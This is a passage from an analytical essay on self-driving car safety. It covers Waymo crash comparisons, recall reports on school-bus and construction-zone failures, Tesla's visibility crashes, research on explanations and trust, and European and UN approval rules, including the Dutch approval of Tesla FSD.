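| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

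The last row is the most informative about how the cars drive. In an ordinary front-to-rear crash, one car hits another from behind, so the human driver would be the one in front in about half of the 169 expected crashes. If Waymo's cars never hit the vehicle ahead but were hit from behind as often as human drivers are, they would have about 85 such crashes. They had 88, which is consistent with cars that rarely hit the vehicle ahead and can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

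It also bears on the worry that automated cars get hit from behind because they brake where no person would. Even if all 88 crashes happened this way, the total would be only three more than expected, a difference well within chance. Waymo's cars may still brake strangely at times, but this has not visibly increased the number of injury crashes of this type.

The human benchmark is an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as TechSpot points out, so an attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo's benchmark also covers city streets but not freeways. The comparisons also depend on which crashes are counted. In San Francisco, Waymo's injury crashes were 90% below its benchmark, compared with the 35% that IIHS found for all reportable crashes. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which probably explains some of the gap.

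Fewer studies have examined how crash risk varies with light and manoeuvre. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents*, compared about 2,100 crashes of cars with automation and 35,000 of ordinary cars. Automated cars did better in most conditions, but their odds of crashing were 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk and about twice as high when turning. The crashes are several years old, and the records didn't include how many miles each kind of car drove at dusk. Waymo's results at intersections suggest that turning, at least, is no longer a general weakness.

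None of this identifies a perceptual variable, since policies that brake by different cues could produce the same crash table.

### Failures that people seldom make

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 miles per hour for such a bus and then drove past it. Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car off. Someone watching the September 22 incident would probably have guessed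 that the car had missed the stop arm.

It is hard to imagine a person making that mistake. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, though it had already replaced the software by November 17. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin again passed a stopped school bus, apparently for a different reason. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators at the NTSB, the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. To a bystander, the two failures would have looked much the same. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the car's behaviour was human-like, although the process that led to it was not.

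On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after the new software was in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

In other cases the cars detected the danger and carried on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that detected flood water it might not be able to cross on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit, slowed down, and drove in. Waymo's interim remedy kept the cars away from faster roads that might flood, but did not change the driving policy. Alpamayo-1.5 failed in a similar way when it registered an obstacle but planned a path into it.

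Freeway construction zones have been the most persistent problem. In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs, and on May 18 seven in the San Francisco area drove between the cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first fault is quite different from the second, because the car recognises the zone but gives it too little weight.

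Waymo updated the software in June and returned to the freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, none with injuries. Another Waymo car briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California then banned Waymo from its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company withdrew from freeways nationwide. It recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice, once over the closed lanes and once because they didn't always stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. As of November 30, it had no remedy for the hand-signal problem.

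Tesla's best-documented failures concern vision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In these crashes, Tesla's camera-only system did not detect that its cameras' view was degraded, or gave no warning until just before impact. In some, it had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

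Glare blinds human drivers too, but they usually notice and slow down. The nine crashes also qualify the idea that a camera-based car is the most likely to have learned human perceptual variables. Even if Tesla's network times its braking by the growth of an object's image, it can't do so once it loses the image. According to Electrek, a separate NHTSA investigation covers 58 incidents in which Teslas broke traffic rules, for example by running red lights or crossing into opposing lanes.

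### What a recall report can reveal

These records are some of the only public evidence of why a deployed system did something, and the manufacturer chooses the wording. When Waymo writes that its software "reasoned" that it should proceed, the word could refer to a hand-written rule, a learned score or both. Waymo uses large learned models with a separate system that checks their paths, but it doesn't report which of these failed, so outsiders can't tell whether the fault was in a learned strategy or a programmed one.

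The reports are more useful as a source of tests. A policy that has stopped for a bus may start again to get out of the way, so testers should vary how much room the bus has while its stop arm stays out. A policy that responds only to the stop arm would stay stopped however much room the bus had. Testers could not have designed this test from crash statistics, because there were no crashes.

### Does an explanation make trust more accurate?

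Trust matters most in cars that still need a driver. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes people who plainly trusted Tesla's system more than the company says they should. An explanation helps only if it raises trust when the car is right and lowers it when the car is wrong.

In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015), Jeamin Koo and colleagues put 64 people in a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. Some heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and some heard both. Those who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason. Hearing both produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings, so people may not prefer the explanation that helps them most.

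In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Daniel Omeiza and colleagues studied what happens when the car's perception is faulty. In an immersive simulator, 39 people rode with explanations that were either vague or specific. Specific explanations made passengers feel safer when the car made few perceptual errors, but more anxious when it made many, because the explanations exposed the errors. That anxiety is a good sign, since there was something to worry about. But vague explanations that concealed the errors also left people feeling less safe, and that reaction is harder to call accurate.

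Wrong explanations can reduce people's trust in a self-driving car even when it drives well. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Robert Kaufman and colleagues showed 232 people simulated drives in which the car's explanations were correct or contained errors. The errors reduced people's comfort in relying on the car, their confidence in it and their satisfaction with the explanations. Participants also rated the car's driving ability lower when its explanations contained errors, although it drove identically in every version.

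Whether those people were right to lose trust depends on the car's design. If the car uses the explanation to calculate its decisions, as in one version of the Concept-Wrapper Network, a wrong explanation is a warning about the next decision. If a language model produces the explanation alongside the path, the explanation may have little to do with the driving, in which case losing trust over it is a mistake. A fluent, correct explanation is likewise little reason to trust a model whose path hardly depends on it, but passengers cannot tell which kind of car they are in.

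These experiments mostly measured how people felt. A direct test of whether people's trust is accurate would show them a mix of safe and unsafe drives, with and without explanations, and count how often they chose to take over when they needed to and when they didn't. An explanation that only raises trust would reduce both counts.

People don't seem to want a car that drives exactly as they do. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017), Chandrayee Basu and colleagues had 15 people drive in a simulator and later ride in cars with different driving styles, including their own. The participants, who didn't know that one of the styles was theirs, preferred a style more defensive than their own and tended to believe it was theirs. With so few people the result is tentative, but it suggests that a policy trained to copy its owner's driving faithfully would disappoint the owner.

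### What approval measures

European authorities must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Traditionally, they test its parts against fixed requirements, such as whether the brakes stop the car within a given distance. Nobody can check a driving policy that way, because the number of possible situations is unlimited.

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, analyses how the EU dealt with uncertainty in Regulation 2022/1426, its first approval framework for fully automated driving. The regulation limits each system to an operational design domain, the roads and conditions it is meant for. Authorities test how the whole system behaves in a set of scenarios, without examining how its components work. Testing on public roads and surveillance after sale are meant to catch what the scenarios miss. Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty and that the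 public become subjects in a continuing experiment.

Other rules use a human driver as the standard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than the average driving used in the crash comparisons, but it is harder to measure because police records don't list careful drivers separately.

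UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, turns the idea into numbers. It includes a model of a competent driver who needs 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and a further 0.75 seconds to begin braking. It also specifies when the system must be able to avoid a slower car that cuts in. Provided the other car's sideways movement has been visible for long enough, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, as that car enters the lane, is more than

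$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s},$$

where $v$ is the closing speed. At 20 metres per second, the limit is about 2 seconds, or 40 metres. At 10 metres per second, it is 1.2 seconds, or 12 metres.

The rule is expressed as a time to contact, but its threshold depends on the deceleration needed to avoid the other car. The first term is the time to contact at which steady braking at 6 m/s² is just enough to avoid a collision, and the second allows for a short delay. A system that always braked at the same time to contact would therefore be following a different logic. The rule applies only to the result, so a car that avoids the collision passes whether it used tau, a laser or any other method.

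None of these rules requires a manufacturer to show which perceptual variables its policy uses or what its internal features encode. Besides assessing how a system drives, authorities applying UN Regulation 157 audit the manufacturer's documents on the system's design and safety analysis, some of which stay with the company for inspection. Such documents can describe the strategy of a system built from a chain of hand-written modules, but for an end-to-end model they can cover the training data, architecture and test results and still leave the strategy unknown. The EU's AI Act requires some high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret, but it leaves type-approved cars largely to the vehicle rules.

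### The dispute over Tesla in Europe

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is legally driver assistance, and the person at the wheel remains responsible, so it did not go through Regulation 2022/1426. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it on April 10, 2026, under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, and Article 39 of the EU's approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology. Traficom (2026), the Finnish authority, explains that such an approval is provisional and national, but starts a procedure that can extend it to the rest of the EU.

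RDW says it examined the system for more than a year and a half, on its test track and on public roads, and that using it correctly "makes a positive contribution to road safety". The programme included over 1.6 million kilometres on European roads and 4,500 track scenarios, according to Electrek (2026). RDW says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it also carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own and compared cars using the system with recent Teslas without it. It also made Tesla report monthly instead of annually. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres since approval, according to Tesla North's *How Dutch Regulators Proved Tesla FSD Was Safe Before European Approval* (2026).

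The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels road safety organisation, objects to both the system and the way it is being approved. In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), it argues that hands-off driving and manoeuvres the system starts itself raise serious safety concerns, and that the system seems to go beyond even the planned extension of UN Regulation 171. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), it complains that a committee meeting in private could allow such driving across Europe on the basis of one national approval. Popa notes that Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed. The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation that found the evidence weaker than Tesla claims.

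The two sides also disagree about where the evidence came from. Tesla North reports that RDW's experts reviewed and validated Tesla's statistical analysis. But Sterling reports in *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval* that RDW told Reuters it had not relied on data submitted by Tesla. Both may be true if RDW treated Tesla's analysis as a supplement, but outsiders can't check this without the file.

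Distance alone can't show how safe the system is. At the average American rate of police-reported crashes, 1.6 million kilometres would produce about two, and an average driver would have a one-in-seven chance of having none. The track scenarios matter more, because testers can fill them with rare events. RDW's comparison is also difficult to interpret, because a Tesla with the system on is driven by a policy and a person who corrects it. A good record for the pair is weak evidence of how well the policy drives, and it depends on people continuing to pay attention, which is ETSC's worry.

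The original approval allowed the system to exceed speed limits by up to 50%, but on November 3 RDW announced that it had approved Tesla's request to reduce this margin to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Where the limit is 50 kilometres per hour, the old margin allowed 75, which more than doubles a car's braking distance. Many drivers speed, and a policy trained on their driving would learn to do the same, so the regulator in this case asked for, or at least welcomed, less human-like driving.

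EU-wide approval needs the support of 15 of the 27 member states (55%), together representing 65% of the population. Stan (2026), in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*, reports that Germany's transport minister backs approval, and Prior (2026) counted 12 states in favour by late November. The committee may vote on December 15, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). By then the product will have a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving.

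### Inspection or outcomes

People who would judge a car only by its results can cite Waymo's table, which shows that its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections over 271 million miles. That benefit does not depend on whether the cars look at intersections as a person does. Examiners also license human drivers without inspecting their brains. Inspecting learned policies might even do harm, if regulators favoured policies with readable features over policies that crash less. The inspection methods are also immature. In Gagvani and colleagues' planner, what a feature responded to poorly predicted whether it would cause braking.

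One reason to inspect a driving policy is that road deaths are too rare to measure its safety quickly. If people cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, a car would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was safer than they are. No company can drive that far before approval, and the software will change before its cars cover that distance afterwards.

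The school-bus release shows how quickly a record goes out of date. It was on the road for about seven weeks before Waymo began to replace it. At NHTSA's estimate of roughly two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 14 million miles in that time. Waymo's usual rate would produce about 0.15 serious-injury crashes over that distance. Even if the release had made such crashes five times as common, the chance of seeing none would have been roughly even. A long series of different policies drove the 271 million miles, and the latest one has driven only a small share of them.

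Defenders of outcome testing reply that companies can count less serious events. Waymo found the school-bus fault within weeks, before anyone was hurt, by monitoring how often its cars passed stopped buses. This works well for failures that somebody has thought to count. It was less useful for finding a lasting fix, because a company can easily correct one cause of a behaviour and leave another in place. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses and entering closed freeway lanes after the company changed the software.

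The disagreement is therefore partly about what each method is for. Crash rates are the better evidence of whether a fleet has been safe on the kinds of road it has used. They don't establish whether a new release will be safe, or whether the fleet will be safe on a new kind of road, and Waymo's benchmark left out the freeways where California found the hazard. Knowing the policy's strategy would help in these cases because it would suggest which situations to test. If a system has hand-written parts, its design documents can describe some of that strategy. An end-to-end model may have no such documents, so inspecting the model is more necessary, but it is also harder.

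Regulators could start by adding the cue-conflict test, in which a car approaches vehicles of different widths at different speeds, to the approval scenarios. The test needs only a track or a simulator and doesn't require inspecting the network's internals. It would show which cue a policy uses to decide when to brake, and therefore where it is likely to brake late.
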